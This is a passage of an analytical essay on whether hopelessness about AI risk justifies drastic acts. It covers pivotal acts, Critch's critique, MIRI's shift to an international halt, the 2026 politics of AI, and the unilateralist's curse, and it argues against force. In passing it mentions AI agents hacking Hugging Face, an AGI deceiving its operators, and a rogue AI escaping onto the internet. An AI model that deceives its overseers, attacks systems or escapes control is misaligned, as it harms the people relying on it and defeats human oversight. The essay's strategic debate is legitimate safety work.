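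These replies are much stronger against some drastic acts than others. If several governments have examined a plan and its authors have answered the objections, it isn't a harebrained scheme in Yudkowsky's sense, even if it involves force. It still has to pass the arithmetic, but its authors can defend their estimate of r.

### Why the post counts in log odds

When survival looks very unlikely, even excellent work seems pointless. As Yudkowsky puts it, doubling humanity's chances only takes them from 0 percent to 0 percent. A scheme that promises to change everything at once then becomes attractive, even if it is a poor one.

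Yudkowsky therefore measures progress in log odds and calls the units "dignity". He pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises as humanity's preparations improve, steeply in the middle and slowly at either end. A project that would raise the chance of survival by many percentage points in the middle of the curve barely changes it at the bottom, even though the work is just as good. Log odds turn the curve into a straight line, so the same improvement counts equally anywhere along it.

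For example, one bit doubles the odds of survival, which raises the chance from 0.1 percent to about 0.2, or from 33 percent to 50. Ten bits would raise it from 0.1 percent to about 50. Someone who looks only at percentages would see almost no change over the first few doublings and might give up or try something drastic, even though each doubling was necessary. Yudkowsky says enough people might contribute enough bits, but warns readers not to count on it. He expected a handful of useful projects and much more bad news.

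Another reader of Ladish's essay defended "dignity" as a practical guide, arguing that people can often tell which of two plans is saner and more careful even when both seem to leave no chance of survival. The reader acknowledged that this argument depends on that sense being more reliable than direct estimates of survival. It may well be, since people have long experience judging how careful work is and none judging extinction. But people guided by dignity can also favor whatever looks respectable, and they might rate an unconventional policy poorly for no good reason.

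### Ladish's reply and the outs nobody has listed

Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked its name. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, and he found it demotivating. He preferred the image of a losing card player who keeps looking for an out.

Ladish thought playing to one's outs might mean spending most of the time looking for them. People could search for alignment methods that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would give everyone more time. He said in the discussion that he didn't currently know of any outs and was working on things that an out would probably require. Someone in that position has no desperate plan to carry out, which is why he denied that looking for outs licenses bad plans.

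Several readers doubted that the denial was enough. Joe Collman pointed out that people facing AI don't know their outs the way a card player does. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs a person can think of may be a small fraction of those that exist. The mistake is easy to make because a planner can assume, without ever saying so, that no one else will find an approach they missed. They can then wreck several outs they never noticed while believing they are playing to the only one.

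Another reader observed that a losing player may have misjudged the position, and the next few turns may be less devastating than she fears. This out is particularly easy to miss. In the card game described earlier, the all-out attack won one game in thirty, and keeping the creature home was certain to lose. Now suppose there is one chance in ten that the opponent is weaker than she thinks, and that in this case she would win half the time, but only if she had kept her creature home to defend. Allowing for this modest chance that she is wrong about how badly she is losing makes holding back better than attacking, because it now wins one game in twenty.

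The equivalent in AI strategy is the chance that the pessimism is mistaken, and a pessimist who says there are no outs has usually not counted it.

Even good individual judgment may not be enough when many people act separately, unlike in a card game, where one player plays one hand. One reader expected that a hundred people playing to their own outs, with no shared leadership, would do a lot of random things, often at cross-purposes. One person's out might be an agreement between the leading companies, which requires them to trust one another. Someone else's might be to leak a company's secrets and embarrass it into stopping, which would make such an agreement harder to reach.

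Another objection was that the card game makes winning the only thing that matters. A drastic action that improved humanity's chances by 2 percent might be worth a great deal of suffering, and one that improved them by 0.02 percent might not be, but a player who cares only about winning would take either one if no better out existed. The same reader noticed a gap in Ladish's denial. Even if most violent plans are bad, the *best* available plan could still be violent when every plan has a tiny chance of working. Ladish's answer doesn't rule that out, but counting the savable worlds that the plan would ruin does in most cases.

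Ladish replied to these worries that too few people were trying to come up with good plans, and that this was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. The day before, a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt the researcher's motivation. Ladish thought Yudkowsky was excellent at finding flaws, which the field needed, but that this discouraged people from proposing anything. He admitted he didn't know how large the effect was.

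Collman agreed that the essay would push most readers in a good direction, but he worried that a few exceptions could outweigh the benefit because destructive plans are so much easier. If one destructive plan undoes the work of fifty good ones, advice that inspires a hundred good plans and three destructive ones does harm overall. Neither man had evidence about the real proportions, and one researcher's low morale isn't enough to establish them. Still, Ladish's concern doesn't support premise 4. A shortage of good plans is a reason to look for more, and it also means that nobody has yet shown that ordinary plans can't work.

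### Did anyone listen?

A reader of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make predictions that anyone could check before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's 2022 post is a partial exception. He wrote that in the end nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. He also wrote that fear doesn't suddenly make people more reasonable, so nobody should hope that a shock would.

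MIRI had partly changed its mind by the time of its 2024 strategy update. Until recently it had placed much more hope in technical solutions than in governments agreeing to halt AI development. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main work, because it had lost more hope in technical solutions and had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's site for a week. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a Senate forum on AI by asking attendees for their p(doom). MIRI's chief executive, who was there, wrote that at the start of the year MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest.

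The update called the change "a glimmer of hope". It still described policy work as very unlikely to save humanity, though better than any other plan MIRI knew of. MIRI was comparing small chances, as premise 4 also requires, and it chose persuasion.

The same period also brought bad surprises, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected, which made dangerous AI seem closer. Anyone who allows for unknown outs should also allow for unknown dangers, and Yudkowsky thinks the dangers are more common. That is a fair objection to treating unknown outs as a reason for optimism, but it doesn't make a drastic act more attractive, because the act is just as exposed to bad surprises as any other plan.

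MIRI spent the next years preparing to use the opening. By December 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI (2025) reported that its conversations with policymakers were noticeably more productive than a year before. It said that the default outcome was lethal but that "the situation is not hopeless". Its researchers also wrote a detailed proposal for governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes an agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications.

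For most of 2026 there was little sign that this would produce results. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, which found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. On September 4, weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents hacked Hugging Face, Irwin (2026) wrote in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that lawmakers were focused on other matters. The Senate was still on its August recess.

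Four days later Coxon left Anthropic, warning publicly that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said the same before without causing anything like this reaction. Within days, dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced AI (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*).

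Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes him describing a meeting planned with one representative, where about six showed up and asked how much time was left and what they should do. Mowshowitz also reports that the book had already persuaded Representative Greg Casar that AI might cause human extinction. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), delivered to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, said that AI companies could automate their own research any year now. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI partly because he doubted it would behave responsibly. One observer who watched the whole hearing thought most of the senators understood the problem, and one senator asked whether Congress should simply make recursive self-improvement illegal.

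In 2022 Yudkowsky expected Facebook's laboratory to build catastrophic AI if other companies held back. In November 2026 the AI chief of Meta, Facebook's parent company, wrote on social media that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Such a statement is easy for a company to make, and Meta has not stopped building AI, but Yudkowsky's 2022 post would not have led anyone to expect the statement.

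A strategist in 2022 probably wouldn't have put one employee's resignation on a list of outs. Coxon acted alone, but in a way that left everyone else's options open. The reaction also depended on events that nobody trying to save the world had arranged, above all the Hugging Face attack. When lawmakers came looking for advice, MIRI had a book, a draft agreement and a reputation for bluntness. Yudkowsky had recommended roughly this kind of preparation, though he doubted it would ever matter. If someone had bombed a data center in 2024 in the name of AI safety, those lawmakers might not have been willing to talk to Soares.

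### Attention is not yet safety

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin judges that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voters' backlash and that major action is now more likely. Other evidence gives less reason to think the public shares MIRI's fears. Mowshowitz cites a pollster who in the autumn ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, even though 64 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Communities also voted on about 45 local measures on data centers and passed about 33 restrictive ones, but Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that those voters mostly cared about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure.

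The proposals in Congress are serious, but none is law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills that would ban superintelligence. The bills would also halt the training of systems that use more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process exists, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Both are in committee. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three other major proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models.

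The White House prefers voluntary commitments. Six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline follows from an accord signed with President Trump in September. Because these commitments are voluntary, a company can still go ahead even if an auditor finds a danger.

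Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, since AI divides the parties less than most issues do. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considers pretty hard at today's level of concern. Congress could still pass popular measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft, or attach provisions to must-pass bills.

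The political opening is real, but it has not yet made any AI system safer, and one pleasant surprise doesn't prove that others will follow. Still, the events of 2022 to 2026 undermine the confidence that premise 4 requires, because a well-informed pessimist expected nothing from the political route and within two years his own institute had made it a priority.

An underestimate of that kind leads the pessimist to overestimate how many worlds a drastic act could rescue and underestimate how many it could ruin. In the earlier example of a hundred worlds, ten are savable and thirty are lost by default. An act that would rescue a tenth of the thirty and ruin three tenths of the ten gains three worlds and loses three. If governments prove more willing to act than the pessimist thought, and five worlds move from lost by default to savable, the same act gains two and a half worlds and loses four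 and a half. Someone who had performed it on the earlier estimate would have done harm while believing that they were breaking even, and because drastic acts are hard to reverse, they couldn't have taken it back when they learned of the mistake.

A defender of drastic action can fairly argue that waiting is also risky. AI became far more capable during the four years it took lawmakers to pay attention, and action that could have stopped a few laboratories in 2022 might be useless by 2027. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If Congress passes no binding law in that time, or passes one too weak to matter, some pessimists will conclude that persuasion has been tried long enough.

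## Pivotal acts and the belief that persuasion will fail

A pivotal act would stop all AI laboratories at once, whereas sabotaging one would save almost nobody because the others would carry on. Of the drastic acts people have proposed, AI researchers have defended this one most carefully. It also has the strongest case for a high r, the chance that the act saves a world that would otherwise be lost.

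### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act". His entry *Pivotal act*, in the online encyclopedia Arbital, reserves it for actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers once used "pivotal" for catastrophes too, but since late 2021 they have used it only for good events that secure a win or make one far more likely.

Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any person, and a red ace is a good outcome while a black one is a disaster. Raising the chance that the ace is red from 10 percent to 90 percent would be pivotal, while raising it from 50 percent to 51 would be very welcome but not pivotal. He defined the term this strictly because he expected people to stretch it. For example, a researcher with an AI safety grant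 might prefer to write about self-driving vehicles and unemployment, and defend the paper by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries have arms races.

Force is not part of the definition of a pivotal act. One of Yudkowsky's examples is enhancing human intelligence until the best-enhanced people are far smarter than anyone else. Another is running simulated copies of fifty researchers at ten thousand times normal speed, which would give them decades or centuries to work on the control problem. He counts a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

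Many people who use the term "pivotal act" have never read the entry that defines it. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most of them picked the term up from context after it began to spread in 2020 and 2021. They usually mean only an act that stops every rival developer.

### Why one project would have to stop the rest

MIRI (2017) reached the idea by reasoning backwards from a good future. People would need plenty of time to decide what future they wanted, so somebody would first have to end the period in which a careless AI project could destroy the world. That would take some powerful new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get it soon enough was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Some project would therefore have to build an AGI it could control and give it a few engineering tasks,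 just enough to end the danger. The system should have only the abilities it needed, since each extra one would make it harder to control.

The project had to be secure, trustworthy, committed to the common good, and far enough ahead to spend a long time on safety. MIRI did not believe any such project existed. It also didn't require the project to be a single company, since it thought a multinational collaboration might be the first to build AGI. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the outline mostly described what the world needed to do and was not MIRI's plan for itself.

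Yudkowsky put the argument bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he estimated that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Even if all the powerful developers held back together, he argued, they would only delay this unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

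Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't help for a careful laboratory to build a weak, harmless AI. He compares it to a sponge, which is also harmless but won't prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later. In his view, while only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must therefore use it to stop the rest.

His usual example is destroying all the world's AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. He could then ask whether a proposed way of controlling AI would work on a system that strong. He also argued that no weak pivotal act exists, because any system powerful enough to stop every other developer is dangerous if its makers have got it slightly wrong.

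Yudkowsky's standard of success shows how much he thought was already lost. He would accept a system that carried out such a task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Read literally, that allows a 49 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone who thought extinction nearly certain otherwise should accept such a system, though it would be too dangerous for someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. Yudkowsky added that anyone who got close to this standard could probably bring the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort.

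Soares defended the idea against a different worry, that a few people would gain control of everyone's future. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he wrote that a competent worldwide collaboration would ideally manage the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he argued, the job falls to whoever happens to be "at ground zero", but those people must not use it to impose their own values. He asked readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place for all time. In his view, the people at ground zero should end the immediate danger and then leave the larger questions to some process that lets moral views develop.

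A reader objected that no such process is neutral, because choosing one already reflects somebody's values. That seems right, though a group that stops the danger and then steps back still takes much less power than a group that rules. Soares has a harder problem in explaining why anyone should trust the group to step back. He replied that people competent enough to solve alignment would tend to see the moral hazard, and that the serious researchers he knew were all trying to avoid it. Under that answer, governments and rival companies would be relying on the good character of people they had never met.

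### Where hopelessness comes in

Most of this argument concerns technology, but the claim that nobody outside the laboratory will stop the other projects in time expresses hopelessness about people. It applies premise 4 of the argument from hopelessness to governments. Yudkowsky wrote that the opponents of any forced halt were about as strong as its supporters. Soares thought that bringing all the relevant work under one global project "isn't attainable", and that committees would manage the transition badly.

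A person doesn't have to despair of persuasion to favor a pivotal act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has a safe and very powerful system. If it uses force, it rescues 40 percent of the worlds in which governments would have failed to stop the other projects, but ruins 20 percent of the worlds in which they would have succeeded, perhaps by starting a war. By the earlier formula, the act is worth taking only if the chance that governments would fail is above one third. Someone who puts that chance at one half should favor the act, and someone who puts it at one in five should oppose it.

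However, that example depends on the system being safe. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain it. Anyone pessimistic about the control problem must therefore be pessimistic about the pivotal act too, as Yudkowsky was. The argument can't justify desperate measures with today's tools, because only someone who had already solved the control problem could carry out the act it defends.

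### Critch's answer

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher, attacked the idea in April 2022 in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had heard the same argument from dozens of people. Some were joking, or joking in a way that was hard to tell from sincerity, which he thought could frighten outsiders. At least a dozen meant it. He set the argument out like this:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
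2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two statements, except that in the second he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". The amended statement still requires unsafe projects to stop, but it doesn't specify who must stop them, so the third statement no longer follows.

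He then describes how others could come to help. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had no stake in the matter and hadn't believed such things were possible. Some of them will start working on regulation, so by the time anyone has an AGI, the company won't have to make every judgment and do all the enforcing itself.

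The events of 2026 don't fully support either side. The Hugging Face attack accidentally demonstrated the kind of surprising ability Critch meant. Lawmakers began to respond after Coxon's resignation, before any company had a system capable of a pivotal act, which Critch had predicted and many pessimists had not. But there is still no binding law, so his opponents can still argue that getting lawmakers' attention doesn't mean getting their help.

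### Harm before anyone acts

Critch's other main objection is that planning a pivotal act does damage even if nobody carries it out. He defines force as anything that violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. Sabotage, threats and propaganda campaigns to shut rivals down all count, even if nobody gets hurt.

A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who can tolerate an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. Those people will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will notice. Trust also suffers within the laboratory. As the laboratory grows, colleagues know each other less well, and a new employee who questions the plan can look like a potential traitor. Critch later added that a chief executive would have reason to be nervous about such a staff. People willing to violate everyone else's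 boundaries for the greater good might do the same to their employer, for example by leaving with the AI on a thumb drive.

If the laboratory eventually has a powerful system, its staff will have waited years to make a difference. They will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves or shut the laboratory down, when the staff should be checking whether the system is safe.

Rivals will also probably learn of the plan, because employees change jobs and talk. Other companies will then know that one laboratory is willing to destroy their equipment, and their staff may fear for their own safety if the operation goes wrong. This threat gives the companies a new reason to build advanced AI first and less reason to be careful.

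A forum post titled *Claim* models this worry as a simple game in which two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. Racing risks a catastrophe, which both value at −1, while the status quo is worth 0. Each would rather build the first friendly AI than see the other do it. The model first assumes that whoever builds it immediately controls all further AI development, as a pivotal act would allow, so the world faces the risk only once.

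Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, and that winning is worth 1, seeing the rival win is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −1. If the rival is racing, a developer who stays out has an expected payoff of −0.4. Joining raises it to −0.1, because it gives the developer an even chance of being the winner and adds no danger if the winner can stop the other project. Both therefore race, and both do worse than if neither had. If no one could stop the second project, it would add a second 40 percent risk. Joining would then be worth −0.46, so the developer would do better to stay out. In this simple setting, joining the race is worthwhile only because of the prospect of a pivotal act.

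Real companies already compete for profit and prestige, and neither Critch nor the model shows how much a rival's secret plan would add to that competition. This matters because the plan does harm even in the many cases where the laboratory never gets to use it. Suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance of being first to build a safe AGI, and that if it is first, there is a 70% chance that governments would fail to stop the other projects. Suppose also that using force would save humanity in 30% of the cases where governments would fail, but would doom it in 30% of the cases where they would have succeeded. Having the plan then adds 1.2 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. If the fear it causes in the years beforehand lowers that chance by more than 1.2 points, the laboratory should never have adopted the plan, even if using force would have been right once it was first.

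Critch still supports what he calls Idea A, that humanity should develop the means to disable AI hardware quickly in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet or an irresponsible country building one unsafely. He prefers disabling hardware to using explosives or mass persuasion because it would do less collateral damage. He rejects Idea B, that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build those means.

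The equipment might be the same under both ideas. But a company that builds AGI and can also disable everyone else's computers would be judging its own competitors. It would also rely on its AGI to design or carry out the operation, and the AGI might be deceiving it. A public body with the same equipment would not be competing to build AGI, though other countries might still fear it if one government controlled it.

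### Many hands instead of one

In June 2022 Critch followed up with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He still wanted humanity to make a large change of direction, but he objected to relying on a single person, institution or AI system for the whole change. A pivotal process would reach the same result through many actors, each responsible for part of it.

His example is an "immune system" for AI, in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed and built the devices and installed them in their own jurisdictions.

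Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, but concluded that an act powerful enough to stop every dangerous project would be unsafe for any one actor to attempt. A pivotal process can happen piece by piece, so the participants don't change the whole world at once, and nobody has to recruit people who think like villains. He expected such a process to be safer and more practical than a pivotal act, but he didn't promise that humanity would manage the coordination.

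Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network and monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about destroying chips to be frank about how frightening plans of this size are. He suggested that Critch's version might need a world dictatorship.

A hardware and software engineer who joined the discussion raised good objections to the example, saying that a false alarm might mean firing a weapon into another country and doubting that "evidence of a rogue AI" described anything a machine could look for. Another reader argued that crude detectors would either shut down everything or miss the real threat, while precise ones would need constant updates, and a clever AI could attack the updating system.

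But Yudkowsky's questions, including "who decides?", are just as awkward for a pivotal act, where the laboratory decides. When states and companies build a network in stages, some of them can object, withdraw or discover that the detectors don't work before the whole network is running. That is an advantage over a pivotal act, though a coalition of powerful countries could still coerce a weak one.

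### The pessimists' replies

One reader of Critch's April post denied that anybody was committing a fallacy. The reader argued that supporters of pivotal acts know outsiders could help, but are much more pessimistic about gathering the evidence and persuading global institutions to use it. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote, arguing that it is no use telling supporters the job belongs to the United Nations if they have no way to make the United Nations care.

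The reply succeeds as a point about logic, since the conclusion follows much more naturally once one adds the premise that no one else will help. But the argument then depends mostly on that premise, which the people Critch was answering had rarely defended at any length. The reader's complaint also applies to pivotal acts, since "the first laboratory should do X" is not a plan for anyone who doesn't run the first laboratory. The reader partly conceded this, and said that urging such acts on companies one can't influence may be both harmful as discussion and of little practical use.

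Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, wrote a longer reply to the June post. He was willing to pursue a process if that turned out to be the most promising route. He didn't want to rule out acts in advance, because he expected something fairly sudden and local to be necessary, even if it was much less extreme than destroying chips. He also worried that flaws would be hard to spot in plans with many steps and participants, and that such plans would move too slowly.

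Bensinger pointed out that a "safer" laboratory could mean one that is less likely to cause a disaster itself or one that makes a disaster less likely overall. Renouncing pivotal acts achieves the first but may not achieve the second. Similarly, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked testing, which reduced the risk that a test would harm someone, but the lack of tests did far more harm. In the earlier arithmetic, looking only at h, the worlds an act would ruin, leaves out the worlds it might rescue. Critch does need to account for those worlds, and he argues that other people would rescue them.

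Bensinger thought speed mattered because he expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first one being built unless somebody intervened. He also thought careful projects would already be slower than careless ones, and that extra hurdles might leave them too little time or tempt them to cut corners. But he did not want anyone to rush. He wrote that the first rule was not to destroy the world oneself, and he rejected the idea that an action is justified just because something must be done.

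His last complaint was that many people who believe a pivotal act will be necessary don't say so, because they expect condemnation instead of argument. He thought that if they turn out to be right, humanity will have only a hasty plan when it needs one that people have spent years examining. A researcher who reads that such people think like villains might well decide to keep quiet, though Critch had not asked for silence.

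Critch's fear of alarming rivals and Bensinger's fear of silence support opposite conclusions, but they concern different people. When academics, officials and nonprofit researchers debate whether humanity might ever need a pivotal act, they don't threaten anyone's computers. A company close to building AGI would pose that threat if it adopted a pivotal act as its policy.

### What the two sides would have to settle

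Both sides believe that somebody must stop unsafe projects, so their dispute is largely about how much time there is to do it. Yudkowsky put the gap between the first AGI and a competitor's fatal one at six months to a few years. A legislature that needs three years to act is too slow if the gap is six months, but may be fast enough if warning signs start several years before AGI, as Critch's proposal requires.

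They also disagree about how capable an AI must be before it helps. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* (2026), a reappraisal of Yudkowsky's essay by a writer from outside the field, argues that talk of pivotal acts makes the situation look more hopeless than it is by leading readers to assume that only an overwhelmingly powerful system could make a difference. A more limited AI might speed up alignment research, show legislators convincing evidence of danger or help people coordinate. None of these alone would stop every rival, but together they might make a halt achievable. According to the same writer, Yudkowsky considers such measures woefully insufficient.

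In the discussion of Critch's June post, a participant attributed some of this to a difference in temperament. People who expect history to change abruptly tend to look for one decisive event, while people who expect gradual change look for many small shifts that add up. The strict definition of a pivotal act excludes small shifts, so anyone who searches only for pivotal acts will never find a plan made of small shifts.

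In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares acknowledged that enough technical mastery might in principle make up for unsolved political problems. A reader of Critch's April post wrote that someone who could align a godlike AI in a basement would need no political support, while someone with unlimited political power would need no technical skill. Nobody is in either position, so any real strategy needs some of both. A pessimist about alignment research therefore needs politics more than most people do.

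Doubt about governments is reasonable. Christiano, who disputed much of *AGI Ruin*, agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that even if everyone recognized the risk, the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way. But the case for a pivotal act requires a stronger claim, that one laboratory is more likely to build a controllable AGI, judge correctly that it is safe and use it well than governments are to restrain a few companies.

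### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI now compares those chances differently. In April 2026 it published a *Summary* of its governance team's research on how governments might respond to advanced AI. One option is a national project, in which the United States races to build superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage. This is close to a pivotal act by a state, and MIRI rejects it as too dangerous because it would probably end in loss of control and would give other powers strong reasons to attack or sabotage it first, much as Critch expected frightened companies to react. MIRI argues that even if the United States won the race, the AI systems would end up with the power.

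MIRI also rejects a world in which countries restrain each other by threatening sabotage, since that could lead to war and would require each country to spot a dangerous project in time. It favors an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would monitor advanced chips, restrict the publication of some algorithms and steer key researchers toward safer work. They could start building this machinery before agreeing on whether to use it.

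The off switch resembles Critch's Idea A in that humanity, rather than any AI developer, would hold the emergency power. But MIRI seems to have arrived at it differently. MIRI changed its priorities in 2023 partly because it had lost more hope in technical solutions, and a pivotal act requires an AI that someone can control. *AGI Ruin* had also allowed for the new policy, because Yudkowsky wrote that restraint would only delay disaster *unless* progress stopped across the whole Earth, though in 2022 he treated such a stop as unattainable.

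The reappraisal of *AGI Ruin* takes the newer position as evidence that the essay was wrong to say humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI. Training the most advanced models takes ever more computing power and the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people, so determined governments could hold development back for far longer than two years. One commenter answered that a treaty would help enormously but that somebody in a small country might eventually build AGI anyway. On that view, a halt gives people more time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

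In May, MIRI (2026) still thought that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, Yudkowsky compares his confidence to a physicist's confidence that rocks fall off cliffs. Yet MIRI continues to rely on persuasion. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), lists interviews, six new governance papers and a planned debate at Yale University on whether to ban superintelligence. Near certainty that unrestrained AI would be fatal has not led MIRI to recommend that a company or country seize control.

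Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. If that will comes too late, several companies may each have a system powerful enough to attempt something like a pivotal act. Each would then have to decide whether to be the one to try, and the most confident company could decide for all the others.

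## The unilateralist's curse and the most pessimistic actor

If anyone in a group can act alone, the group will act too often, even when every member is sensible and cares only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He thought a few rabbits would do little harm and would be pleasant to hunt, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have done the same, but however many decided against it, Austin's decision alone was enough to cause the damage.

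In a more recent possible case, a research team synthesized horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, and published its genome. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was an example of the curse, since research that everyone should leave alone still happens if only one scientist in a hundred pursues it.

### How the model works

In the model, N people can each take the same action. Its true value, V, is positive if the action would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Nobody knows V. Each person's estimate equals V plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero.

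Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and let p be the chance that one person's error is large enough to make it look good. All N people hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is

chance of a mistaken act = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues consider an action whose true value is −1, where people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person could act, that person would wrongly do so about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent, and the same calculation gives about 82 percent for ten.

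Nobody in this model is biased toward acting, because each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But someone who underrates a harmful action holds back, which is the right choice, while someone who overrates it enough goes ahead. As the group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which drifts further above the truth. Economists call the same problem in auctions the "winner's curse", because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overrated the prize and so has often paid too much.

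When an action is good, a few overcautious people do little damage, because somebody else will probably take it. Each person can therefore hold out for an estimate that is more than barely positive. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a case in which good and bad actions are equally common and their true values also have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, that person should do so on any estimate above zero. The threshold for each person rises to 0.54 if two people can act, and to 1 if four can.

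They derive a "principle of conformity" from this. When several people could each act alone for the common good, each should be less willing to do so, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often.

### Ten pessimists and one drastic act

The drastic act in the earlier calculation helps only if L, the chance that the world is lost, is above 93.75 percent. Suppose the correct estimate of L from the evidence is 80 percent, so nobody should perform the act.

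But people will misjudge L. Suppose each person's estimate of the log odds of catastrophe, this time in natural logarithms, errs independently with a standard deviation of 1. An error of one unit multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, so about two thirds of people will put the probability of catastrophe between 60 and 92 percent.

The true odds are 4 to 1, and the act looks worthwhile at 15 to 1. The natural logarithms of those odds are about 1.39 and 2.71, so a person has to err upward by at least 1.32 standard deviations to favor the act. One person errs that much about 9 percent of the time. If ten people can each perform the act, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is about 62 percent, and with fifty people it is about 99 percent.

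The most pessimistic of ten such people will typically put L at about 95 percent, and the most pessimistic of fifty at about 97. At those estimates, the calculation favors acting. The person who acts may have reasoned correctly from their own estimate and may be no more error-prone in general than anyone else, but they act because in this case they overestimate the hopelessness more than the others do.

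Needing an accomplice helps less than one might hope. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI systems that may deserve moral concern, points out that plans requiring two people have a version of the same problem. If the drastic act takes two of the ten, the chance of a mistake falls from 62 percent to about 24 percent. If it takes two of the fifty, the chance falls only from 99 percent to 95 percent, so finding one ally in a large community is weak evidence that a plan is sound.

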